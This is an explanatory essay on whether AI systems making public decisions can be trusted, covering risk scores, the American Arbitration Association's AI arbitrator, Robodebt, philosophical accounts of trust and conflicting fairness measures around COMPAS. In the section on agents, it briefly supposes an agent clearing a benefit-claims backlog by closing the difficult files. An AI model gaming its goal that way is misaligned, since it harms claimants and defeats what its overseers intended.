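# Trusting AI systems to make fair decisions for the public good as they near human-level ability

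## AI decisions about people today

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make, or help make, decisions that an official, manager or judge would otherwise make. Public agencies use these systems to choose which benefit claims to investigate, employers to sort job applications, lenders to grant or refuse credit, and some courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. For decades, most of the systems applied fixed rules or statistical formulas. More recently, organisations have added systems that process documents written in ordinary language and produce decisions that appear reasoned.

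People subject to an AI system's decisions have seldom chosen the system and usually cannot inspect it. Trusting a decision means expecting it to be right and to rest on the right reasons. Whether people have good grounds for that trust depends partly on how the system works and partly on how much of the decision an institution has handed over to it.

### Three kinds of system

A risk score comes from a statistical model. The builders collect past records with known outcomes, such as whether defendants missed a court date, and fit a formula to them. In a common form, logistic regression, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and so on. Each x is a fact in the record, such as age or the number of earlier missed hearings, and the fitting procedure sets each weight b so that the formula matches the past outcomes as closely as it can. The formula then gives each new record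 a score between 0 and 1, and somebody chooses the cut-off above which the score triggers action. Errors enter at every stage. The record may be wrong. The outcome in the data may be only a stand-in for the one that matters, as an arrest is for a crime. The population may have changed since the builders gathered the data. Two people with identical records also get identical scores, even if they differ in ways no one recorded.

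A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its estimates, and then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. To get a draft ruling, an organisation gives the model the case file and instructions, and the model generates the ruling piece by piece. The ruling can read well but be unsupported. Courts and professional bodies have disciplined several attorneys for filing citations to cases that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). A model may also overlook an important document or repeat a bias in the text it learned from. *Could AI Adjudicators Become A Reality?* (2026), an article by the law firm Brodies, claims that behind an apparently reasoned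 decision "there is no underlying thought process to examine". The way a model is trained does not establish this, because it leaves open what computation happens inside the model. Still, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision.

An agent is usually a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. Given a goal, it takes a step such as searching a database or sending a message, then uses the result to choose the next step, perhaps hundreds of times without a person in between. Small error rates add up over such a run. If each step is right 99 times in 100, and nothing catches the mistakes, a run of 50 steps finishes without an error about 60 percent of the time. Agents can also fail at alignment, which is how far a system pursues the purposes people gave it and keeps to the limits they set. For example, an agent instructed to clear a backlog of benefit claims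 could do so by closing the difficult files, and a more capable agent might do this more smoothly.

### Counting errors

A system that flags people can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it flags someone it should not, such as an honest claimant who is then investigated for fraud. A false negative occurs when it fails to flag someone it should. The number of each depends on the quality of the model and on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the property the system is meant to detect.

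If a hypothetical agency receives 10,000 claims and 2 percent are fraudulent, it has 200 fraudulent claims and 9,800 honest ones. A model that flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones would produce 180 correct flags and 490 false positives, and would miss 20 frauds. About 73 percent of the 670 people flagged would have done nothing wrong, even though the model flags only one honest claimant in twenty. If 20 percent of the claims were fraudulent, only about 18 percent of the same model's flags would be false.

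An agency that reports only overall accuracy tells the public very little about who bears the mistakes. The model in the example classifies 94.9 percent of the claims correctly. A program that never flagged anybody would classify about 98 percent correctly and catch no fraud.

### Degrees of delegation

The same software can have very different amounts of power over people, depending on the role an institution gives it. In an advice role, the AI makes a recommendation and a person decides. In a reviewed decision, the AI decides, but a person must approve the decision. In a sole decision, the AI decides alone.

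The Resolution Simulator is an AI system that gives advice. The American Arbitration Association (2026), a not-for-profit body that administers private dispute resolution, launched it in March 2026. One party to a possible dispute uploads its documents and receives a simulated, non-binding decision, which lawyers can use to judge whether to settle. The association's AI arbitrator uses the same reasoning and analysis to produce a draft award, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft and turns it into a binding award, which makes it a reviewed decision. The two products differ mainly in procedure.

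In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system came close to deciding on its own who owed the government money, using simple arithmetic. From 2016 it compared the income benefit recipients had declared each fortnight with their annual income on file at the tax office. If a recipient did not supply better records, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year and raised a debt for the difference. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which they had honestly claimed support. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

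The lawyers Gabriel and Latzel draw similar lines in *AI-Assisted Arbitrators*, based on how much cognitive control the AI has relative to the arbitrator. They distinguish AI that helps an arbitrator with drafting but not with the substantive decision, AI that generates a whole award for an arbitrator to scrutinise and adopt, and AI that issues the award without human involvement. For fully autonomous awards, they propose a human arbitrator on appeal.

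The legal status of such awards is uncertain. Amy Schmitz, a law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, doubts that US federal arbitration law would support an award that no human had approved. Brodies notes that the Act governing construction adjudication in the United Kingdom does not require the adjudicator to be a natural person, but the government's default scheme and a widely used family of standard contracts do. In January 2026, California's Senate passed a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI and sent it to the Assembly.

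Formal labels can also mislead about who decides. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party accused a human arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation. A Canadian decision did set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the difficulty of detecting such reliance without a glaring sign such as an invented citation.

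### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree, before or after a dispute arises, to let a neutral third person make a binding decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Both parties must opt in; otherwise the case goes through the ordinary process. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) identifies the AI arbitrator as the first tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. The firm also notes that the documents-only limit excludes any case that depends on whether a witness is believable.

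The American Arbitration Association developed the service with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. It trained the system on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The service runs on OpenAI's models, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a digest of an article in The Verge. In the association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, Bridget McCormack, who led the association at the launch, called the name "AI Arbitrator" shorthand for a series of agents.

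Training on past awards bases the drafts on how construction arbitrators have actually reasoned, but it also carries over any flaws in that reasoning. Gorer argues in *AI Arbitration* (2026) that if earlier awards consistently favoured certain contract clauses or industry practices, the system may do the same. Because awards are often confidential, outsiders would struggle to check whether earlier awards had such a bias.

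The claimant begins a case with a short outline of the issues, which the respondent has ten business days to answer. Each side then sets out its full case in writing, with evidence and legal authorities. There is no hearing. The system summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct any misreading of what they submitted. It then produces a wider summary of the case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties can comment on that too. Next, the system prepares an analysis of the key issues, on which the human arbitrator can give feedback, and drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed, signs and issues. *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's public page on the service, states that the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft award.

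The parties can therefore check whether the system understood the material, but little else. A subcontractor will notice if the system has misread an invoice. If the system has given a delay clause too much weight, the subcontractor will find out only if the mistake remains in the final award, and even then cannot tell whether the system or the arbitrator introduced it.

The American Arbitration Association stresses that its tool does not decide cases on its own and that a human always decides the outcome. In the consent clause of its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties agree that the AI arbitrator will make a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises. Both descriptions can be true, but the clause is more informative because it shows that the human arbitrator starts from an outcome the AI has already written. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The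 Machines* (2026) adds that the AI also selects the arbitrator from the association's national roster.

There is little published evidence of how well the system has performed. The association advertises costs 35 to 45 percent lower and resolution 20 to 25 percent faster. It also told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent if one compares the low ends of the two ranges and then the high ends. Dominic Sinnott, a construction lawyer, gave the association's estimates at launch as 20 to 35 percent for time and 30 to 50 percent for cost. These early figures cannot come from decided cases. A leaflet by the American Arbitration Association (2025) claimed time and cost savings in October 2025, before the service opened, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not yet produced its first award as of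 March 2026.

Quinn Emanuel attributed this partly to the need for both sides to agree. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) found lawyers keen on the idea but reluctant to be the first to try it. The association has since extended the service to commercial disputes. The AI arbitrator's procedure is well documented, but there is no public record of its results yet. The association's page on the service doesn't list the number of cases filed or decided. It also doesn't show how often arbitrators change a draft or by how much, which would reveal more about the human review than any saving in time.

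### How near to human ability

On tasks with checkable answers, the best systems now match or beat skilled people in some fields and remain behind in others. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and METR considers its present tasks unreliable beyond that length. The ARC Prize Foundation tests systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported that the model scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent on one with memory features designed by OpenAI. The best score in March had been below 1 percent. Neither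 measurement covers judgement about people, such as whether a claimant is sincere, or conflicts of value, where competent judges disagree about the right answer. They are also weak evidence of reliability on a single case. A person whose benefits depend on a system that succeeds on half of its long tasks gets one decision, and may have no way to know whether it was right.

Higher scores on such tests will not settle whether the people affected can reasonably trust these decisions to be fair and to serve the public. Two other questions are how that trust should change as the systems become more capable, and whether the officials, arbitrators and citizens who already work with AI accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

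## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a relation between a person, a trustee and a task. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) gives the example of someone who trusts a dermatologist friend to take out his wisdom teeth. The friend may well deserve his trust in other matters, but not for this task. People can make similar mistakes about AI decisions. A claimant who trusts "the system" with her benefit claim may have in mind the software, the company that built it or the agency that uses it. She may expect it to work out the right sum, treat her like everyone else or keep her medical records private. She could have good grounds for one of these expectations and none for another.

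Relying on a system means acting on its output. An observer can see reliance, and it requires no belief about motives. Trust is reliance plus an expectation that the trustee will honour a commitment or act for the right reasons. Trustworthiness consists of the properties that make such trust well placed, and for an AI system these include properties of the people who run it. People's stated trust can differ from their behaviour, so a survey that asks only about trust can miss how much they rely on a system. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts on advice from either.

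### What trust adds to reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust is reliance on a person's goodwill and not just on their dependable habits. Hatherley, who quotes the passage, illustrates it with a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month. The burglar relies on her to leave again next Monday, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. In a later lecture, *Trust*, Baier added that people who trust someone leave that person some discretion over things they care about, and so remain in that person's power. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she explained that trust can begin without any voluntary act or thought of betrayal.

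Russell Hardin holds that a person trusts someone when she believes that he takes her interests into account because they are hers, so that her interests are "encapsulated" in his. He concluded that he would not, in the usual sense, trust a "fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily. Hatherley also quotes this passage.

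Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitment instead of any particular motive. On her account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) retell her example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His co-workers can predict that he will do so tomorrow and feel disappointed if he doesn't, but he wouldn't betray them by stopping, because he never committed to feeding them.

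The standard definition of trust in research on organisations comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes them as defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that this party will do something important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control it. They traced trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. A benefits officer has ability if she works out claims correctly, benevolence if she cares what happens to the claimants, and integrity if she keeps to sound principles even when it is hard. A person can be strong in one of these and weak in another. Psychologists have applied the model to AI, and Everett and colleagues warn that a highly capable system may still be deceptive.

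Reliance can be reasonable without trust. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) gives the example of a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits has good reason to rely on the tax returns but no reason to trust the adviser. If she trusts anyone, it is the boss. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses a case from Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears sanctions. The staff can rely on decent treatment while the fear lasts, but they have no reason to expect it if enforcement lapsed. An agency could put a fallible AI system under similar checks, and claimants could then rely on its decisions as long as the checks worked.

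Philosophers disagree about whether a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it is trustworthy. Pritchard, who takes the case from Jennifer Lackey, thinks that pupils who found out would feel betrayed, because the teacher asserted things she did not believe. But she may not have broken a commitment if she owed them competent teaching of the accepted science. Similarly, an officer who privately thinks a benefit too generous but applies its rules faithfully gives claimants what the law entitles them to. They need her to honour the commitments of her office more than they need her goodwill, so Hawley's commitment-based account fits public decisions of this kind best.

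### Is trusting AI a category mistake?

A category mistake applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks what the number five weighs. Ryan argues that people make such a mistake when they speak of trusting AI. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- To trust someone is to expect them to act out of goodwill or because they owe it to you, so that they can betray you if they fail.
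- Acting out of goodwill takes feelings, and AI has none.
- Owing something takes moral responsibility for keeping or breaking the obligation, and AI cannot bear it.
- Therefore people can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

Some theorists reject the opening premise and treat trust as a rational prediction of good performance. Ryan accepts that AI can meet this standard, but he holds that it describes reliance rather than trust, because it would allow the staff to trust the sexist employer. He also allows that programmers might give AI motivational states, but argues that nothing matters to a system that cannot consciously feel. On responsibility, he discusses Herman Tavani's imagined robot chauffeur, which will not drive through a red light when a passenger urgently needs a hospital. The owner feels let down, but Tavani concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, since the robot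 could not freely have done otherwise.

Hatherley reaches the same conclusion about medical AI. Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because general AI was still speculative when he wrote. A language model that can draft both a ruling and a tax letter is not narrow in that sense, so his argument needs further support to apply to the systems that institutions now use.

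People also trust courts and hospitals, which have no feelings. Ryan argues that if an organisation can itself have a commitment to people, they can trust it as an entity, and if it cannot, they are really trusting its members. Either way, he argues, the trust doesn't extend to the software, so users of eBay trust the company and rely on its website. But if a hospital can itself have a commitment to its patients without feeling anything, then an AI system's lack of feelings cannot by itself rule out trust. The remaining objection is that an AI system cannot take responsibility as a hospital can. A hospital can pay compensation and dismiss a negligent manager, while an AI system has no money or legal standing of its own.

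Kelp and Simion deny that obligations depend on responsibility of this kind. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that anything with a function has something it ought to do. A heart ought to pump blood, and a diagnostic system ought to detect disease. *Beyond the algorithm*, a paper in the same debate, separates two sources of function in their account, the designer's intentions and a history of successful performance. These could give a system different functions, for example if a public agency commissions it to find fraud and then keeps it because it cuts spending.

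Carter and Nyrup object that, on Kelp and Simion's account, a video recommender built to keep people watching would count as fully trustworthy even if it promoted conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. The reply is consistent, but it makes the account less useful to the public. A claimant wants to know whether a system will treat her fairly, and on this account the system has no obligation to do so if nobody made fairness part of its function.

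*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defends a broader use of the word "trust" on two grounds. The first is that people often experience their dealings with AI as a trusting relationship, even when they know that it is not a moral agent. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Ryan could accept all this and still call the trust misplaced, as he does in reply to a similar argument by Mark Coeckelbergh. The second, stronger ground is that people can trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting its designers and testers. How far this trust is justified depends on how trustworthy those people are. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* therefore credits the sceptics with drawing attention to the people behind AI systems, and with making it harder for companies to substitute talk of "trustworthy AI"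 for ethical conduct.

Fei Song suggested extending trust to the whole network of people and machines, if the people are trustworthy and the machines reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can wrong a group systematically even when every part works as it should. Kind officers with accurate software will still disadvantage disabled claimants if the rule they apply does. To judge whether a public decision deserves trust, one has to examine the rule as well as the people and the software.

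Developers now also train language models to act on written statements of values, such as honesty and fairness. Ryan wrote that artificial agents act on criteria or rules set by their designers. This training instead adjusts a model until it tends to respond as the statement describes, including to requests that no developer foresaw. If a motive is a stable tendency to pursue some ends over others, a model could have one, even if developers instilled it, since parents and teachers instil motives too. Hardin would presumably answer that the model serves a claimant's interests because it was trained to, not because they are hers.

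Stated values are weak evidence, because training may have rewarded a model for stating them without making it act on them. The evidence has to come from what a model does when its values and its instructions conflict. Pritchard raises a deeper doubt. He holds that an informant deserves trust only if it believes what it asserts, and that generative AI believes nothing because it learned to mimic human thought from human text. But how a model learned does not settle what happens inside it, and Brodies's claim about AI adjudicators has the same gap. Even a model with real values could not compensate a claimant it had wronged, so the premise about responsibility still holds. It supports a narrower conclusion than Ryan's, which is that people may have grounds to trust an AI system to keep a commitment as long as someone else answers for a breach.

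### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) develops Hawley's idea into a set of definitions. It treats all trust in AI as trust that a system will keep a particular contract, which can cover any behaviour people count on, such as accuracy, privacy or non-discrimination. Under these definitions, a model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if they perceive it as trustworthy in that respect and accept vulnerability to its actions. Trust also requires the person to perceive some risk.

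Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the model's ability to keep its contract could change the person's trust. Trust based on a polished interface is unwarranted, because the interface would look the same if the predictions got worse. This is true even if the model is good and never fails the person. To test how much trust is warranted, they propose measuring people's trust, handicapping or improving the model, and measuring trust again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted.

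Suppose an agency uses a language model to decide applications for hardship payments and promises to treat like cases alike. The promise means little until the agency says what makes two cases alike. Income, rent, dependants and illness might count, while an applicant's name and fluency in writing should not. A tester could then copy 1,000 applications, changing only the name and phrasing in each copy. If the original and the copy get different decisions in 40 of the pairs, the agency has broken its promise in 4 percent of them.

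Some of the 40 differing pairs may come from chance variation in the model's output, which the tester can estimate by submitting the unaltered applications twice. Chance variation also breaks the contract, because identical applicants get different answers, but it needs a different fix. If the applicant with the foreign-sounding name lost in 35 of the 40 pairs, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

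An applicant's trust in the model is warranted if it is based on these results and worse results would reduce it. Another applicant may trust the model because the agency's letters are courteous and mention her circumstances. Her trust would not change if the agency switched to a model that failed 300 of the pairs but wrote equally courteous letters, so it is unwarranted even while the agency keeps the current model under contract.

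The twin test covers only half of the contract, because a model that refused everybody would pass it. Robodebt's error was to treat people with the same annual income alike, whether they had earned it evenly over the year or all in six months. The agency therefore also has to say which differences should change a decision, and the tester needs pairs that differ in those ways. Statistical measures of fairness have a related problem. Jacovi and colleagues note that each one formalises one aspect of what society requires, and that no system can satisfy them all.

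### Track records without explanations

Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways people can gain warranted trust in a model. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a model reasons and finding that it reasons as it should. Extrinsic trust comes from observing the model's behaviour in tests or actual use, or from an expert's opinion of that behaviour. Few claimants could follow a model's reasoning or test 1,000 pairs of applications, so for most, trust in the model would depend on trust in an expert.

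Philosophers disagree about whether evidence from a system's behaviour is enough to justify trust when nobody can explain its outputs. Baron claims that people can appropriately trust such a system if they can safely generalise from past cases. Fan claims that the system's opacity rules this out. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan holds. Ordinary practice gives Baron some support, since patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses even though few of them could follow her reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues give trust based on a doctor's record as an example of extrinsic trust.

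An explanation can still reveal differences that an average hides. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups of applicants than others. An explanation that exposed this pattern would not make the model more accurate, but a loan officer would know when to believe it. Reporting accuracy for each group would do the same, but only if somebody had thought to separate those groups.

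Pritchard argues that a good track record is not enough to justify trust. A parachute that opens 99 percent of the time may have a flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. It is statistically reliable but not safe, because it could easily fail. He argues that trust requires safety and that generative AI lacks it. His evidence is that generative AI invents sources, and that image systems give completely wrong descriptions after changes too small for the human eye to detect. By the same reasoning, a benefits model might decide 99 percent of applications correctly and still change its answer when an applicant writes "flat" instead of "apartment". A twin test might reveal this weakness, which an accuracy figure would not show.

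His verdict on generative AI as a whole is too sweeping, because how easily a system goes wrong varies with the system and the task, and testers can measure it. Parachutes routinely come with a reserve, as Pritchard points out, which makes the jump safe without any improvement to the main canopy. Similarly, an independent check that catches a model's errors could make it safe to rely on the model for a benefits decision. Baron's position is therefore more persuasive for reliance, if the record covers cases like those the system will face. For trust, the record must also show whether the system meets the contract, and a thousand fast decisions that officials accepted do not show that it treated similar cases alike.

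### Healthy distrust

People can have good reason to distrust an AI system that affects them, even if it passes every test. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) describe a health insurer that uses a scoring system to predict its customers' illnesses and raise their premiums. Independent agencies may have certified the system, but the customers know that the insurer stands to gain from overestimating their risks, and they know little about how the scoring works. Paaßen and colleagues call this wariness healthy distrust, a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly felt, towards a particular use of AI in its social setting. The customers might welcome the same scores from a doctor trying to prevent the illnesses.

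The paper draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished risk, which arises from one's own decisions, from danger, which comes from outside. An insurer that adopts an AI system takes a risk, while customers who had no say face a danger. Luhmann linked trust only to risk, so Paaßen and colleagues infer that, from his perspective, it is meaningless to expect people subject to AI decisions to trust the AI. Baier's view that trust needs no voluntary act is more plausible, because a claimant with no alternative can still expect an agency to honour its commitments and feel betrayed when it does not.

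Distrust can also do harm. Kelp and Simion point to AI that diagnoses certain cancers much better than human doctors, and argue that people's wellbeing will suffer if they don't trust it. Paaßen and colleagues accept that healthy distrust may delay useful systems, but consider the delay worthwhile given the many cases of discrimination and surveillance. They add that distrust has to start from something a person does trust, such as her own experience of the task. They also accept that many people cannot act on their distrust. For example, a welfare applicant may have to submit to a system she distrusts.

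Healthy distrust can be hard to tell apart from a general dislike of machines, because the definition includes unreasoned unease. The causal test that Jacovi and colleagues propose helps, since they also apply it to distrust. One can ask whether the customers would distrust the scores less if the insurer gained nothing from high ones. If so, their distrust responds to a real feature of the arrangement. If no change to the system or its owner would affect their distrust, it is not evidence against either.

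### Who answers for a wrong decision

The choice between "trust" and "reliance" matters most after a decision has gone wrong. Ryan objects on practical grounds that the phrase "trustworthy AI" shifts responsibility from companies to their products. He argues that if a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility by saying that the car acted autonomously. Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to deserve the blame. Ryan replies that any company has a duty to see that its products do no harm, and that it would be good if liability made AI companies more cautious. This reply supports compensation better than blame, because a company can fairly owe damages for a harm that none of its staff could have foreseen, even if it would be wrong to call any of them negligent.

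Responsibility for an AI decision can also be divided among so many parties that none accepts it. Hatherley observes that after a fatal misdiagnosis by an AI system, people would look to the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital. A refused hardship payment could involve a developer, the agency that chose the model and the official who approved the refusal, and each could point to the others. An institution can prevent this by declaring in advance who is bound by the commitment. Jacovi and colleagues chose the term "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. In the hardship example, however, the agency made the promise to treat like cases alike. If an applicant can show that her twin application succeeded, the agency should have to reopen her case and pay her, whichever supplier caused the error.

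## Fair outcomes and why the measures of them conflict

An agency can decide most claims correctly and still make most of its mistakes against one group. Outcome fairness concerns whether decisions and errors are distributed among people and groups as they should be. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure it, and some conflict mathematically, so a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

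### Four measures

Suppose a system flags people who probably have some property, such as a serious error in their benefit claim. Most disputes about whether it is fair to two groups involve one of these measures:

- Equal selection rates: the system flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the system wrongly flags the same share of those without the property in each group (the false positive rate), and misses the same share of those with it (the false negative rate).
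- Equal predictive value: a given flag or score means the same probability in every group. If 60 percent of the people flagged in one group have the property, so do 60 percent of those flagged in the other.
- Like treatment of like individuals: two people who are alike in every respect that matters to the decision get the same decision, whatever their group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines the group measures. Let Y be 1 for a person who has the property and 0 for a person who does not. Let S be the person's score, c the cut-off above which the system flags people, and R the person's group. Selection rates are equal if the probability of being flagged, P(S > c | R), is the same for both groups. Error rates are equal if the false positive rate, P(S > c | Y = 0, R), and the false negative rate, P(S ≤ c | Y = 1, R), are each the same for both groups.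 Predictive value at the cut-off (PPV) is P(Y = 1 | S > c, R), the probability that a flagged person in a given group has the property. Calibration compares the groups at each score, and requires that people with the same score be equally likely to have the property whichever group they belong to. A calibrated score can still give unequal PPVs, because a larger share of one group's flagged people may score far above the cut-off.

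In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined mathematically what it means to treat similar people similarly. Their definition requires that a system treat two people no more differently than they differ on a measure of relevant similarity. As in the hardship payments example, someone first has to decide which differences count.

Each measure protects something different. Equal selection rates suit jobs and university places, where a society may want every group represented, but an employer could achieve them by choosing carefully from one group and at random from the other. Equal error rates matter most to honest claimants who face an investigation. Equal predictive value matters to an official who has to act on a score and cannot tell whether it means something different for different people, but careless scoring can also satisfy this measure. A lender who gives everyone in a district that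 district's average default rate may have scores that are accurate on average, yet refuse solvent people because of their neighbours.

### Why they cannot all hold

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people have the property, and in group B, 200 do. In each group, the system misses 40 percent of the people who have the property, and 60 percent of the people it flags have it.

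| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the property | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Missed | 200 | 80 |
| People without the property | 500 | 800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The system has equal predictive value and equal false negative rates, yet it is four times as likely to flag an innocent person in group A as one in group B. Chouldechova showed that this follows from an identity, where p is the base rate and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

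FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Rightly flagged people make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and wrongly flagged people make up (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one, so (1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the identity. The FPR is then 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40 percent, for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10 percent, for group B. The derivation doesn't depend on how the system works, so the same limit applies to a caseworker, a formula and a language model.

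If an agency lowered group A's false positive rate to 10 percent and the system still found 300 of the 500 people with the property, it would wrongly flag only 50 people. In group A, 86 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 60 percent in group B. If the agency also kept group A's PPV at 60 percent, the system could find only 75 of the 500 and would miss the other 85 percent.

Requiring equal selection rates as well makes the conflict worse. The share of a group that a system flags is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate (the share of its members who have the property), FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If both error rates are equal across groups but the base rates differ, the selection rates can match only when 1 − FNR equals FPR. The system would then flag people with the property at the same rate as people without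 it, which is no better than choosing at random.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a related result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. Let x be the average score of people without the property and y the average score of people with it, and suppose x and y are the same in both groups. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the average score in each group must equal the share of its people who have the property. That share is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which requires perfect prediction.

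Better prediction shrinks the conflict. If the system in the example had a PPV of 95 percent and missed only 5 percent of the people with the property, its false positive rates would be 5 percent in group A and 1.25 percent in group B. A person without the property would still be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B, because that ratio depends only on the base rates, but far fewer people would be wrongly flagged.

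An agency can also equalise error rates by setting a different cut-off for each group. Two people from different groups can then get different decisions despite having the same score, which fails to treat like cases alike unless group membership is a relevant difference. Some people would accept this where the scores understate one group's merits, but others consider it discrimination, and in some areas of law it may be.

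### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became public through COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. They found that the tool had rated 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, against 23 percent of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of the Black defendants and 48 percent of the white defendants as low risk. Black defendants were also 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and gender.

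Northpointe replied that COMPAS had equal predictive value for both races above the cut-offs that mattered, and the criminologist Anthony Flores and colleagues found that each score indicated about the same risk of reoffending for both. Chouldechova confirmed both points in data on 6,150 defendants. She also found that the gap in error rates remained at the higher cut-off that some of ProPublica's critics had preferred.

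Both sides had their facts right. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Putting those base rates and ProPublica's error rates into the identity gives predictive values of about 63 and 59 percent. Larson and colleagues had reported the same percentages as a sign that COMPAS was about equally accurate for both races. ProPublica's evidence was therefore compatible with Northpointe's defence. Given the different base rates, any tool with a similar predictive value for both groups would have shown some gap in error rates.

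ProPublica was right that innocent Black defendants were more often wrongly rated high risk, but a difference in base rates alone can produce such a gap, so the scoring formula may not have caused all of it. Northpointe was also right that judges could read a score the same way for either race. That doesn't establish that detaining people based on the score is fair, or that arrests measure offending equally well in both groups.

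The data also contained an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mishandled the two-year window for some defendants, which raised the calculated overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake affected predictive values and base rates, including those Chouldechova took from the same data, but it does not undermine ProPublica's central finding because it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates.

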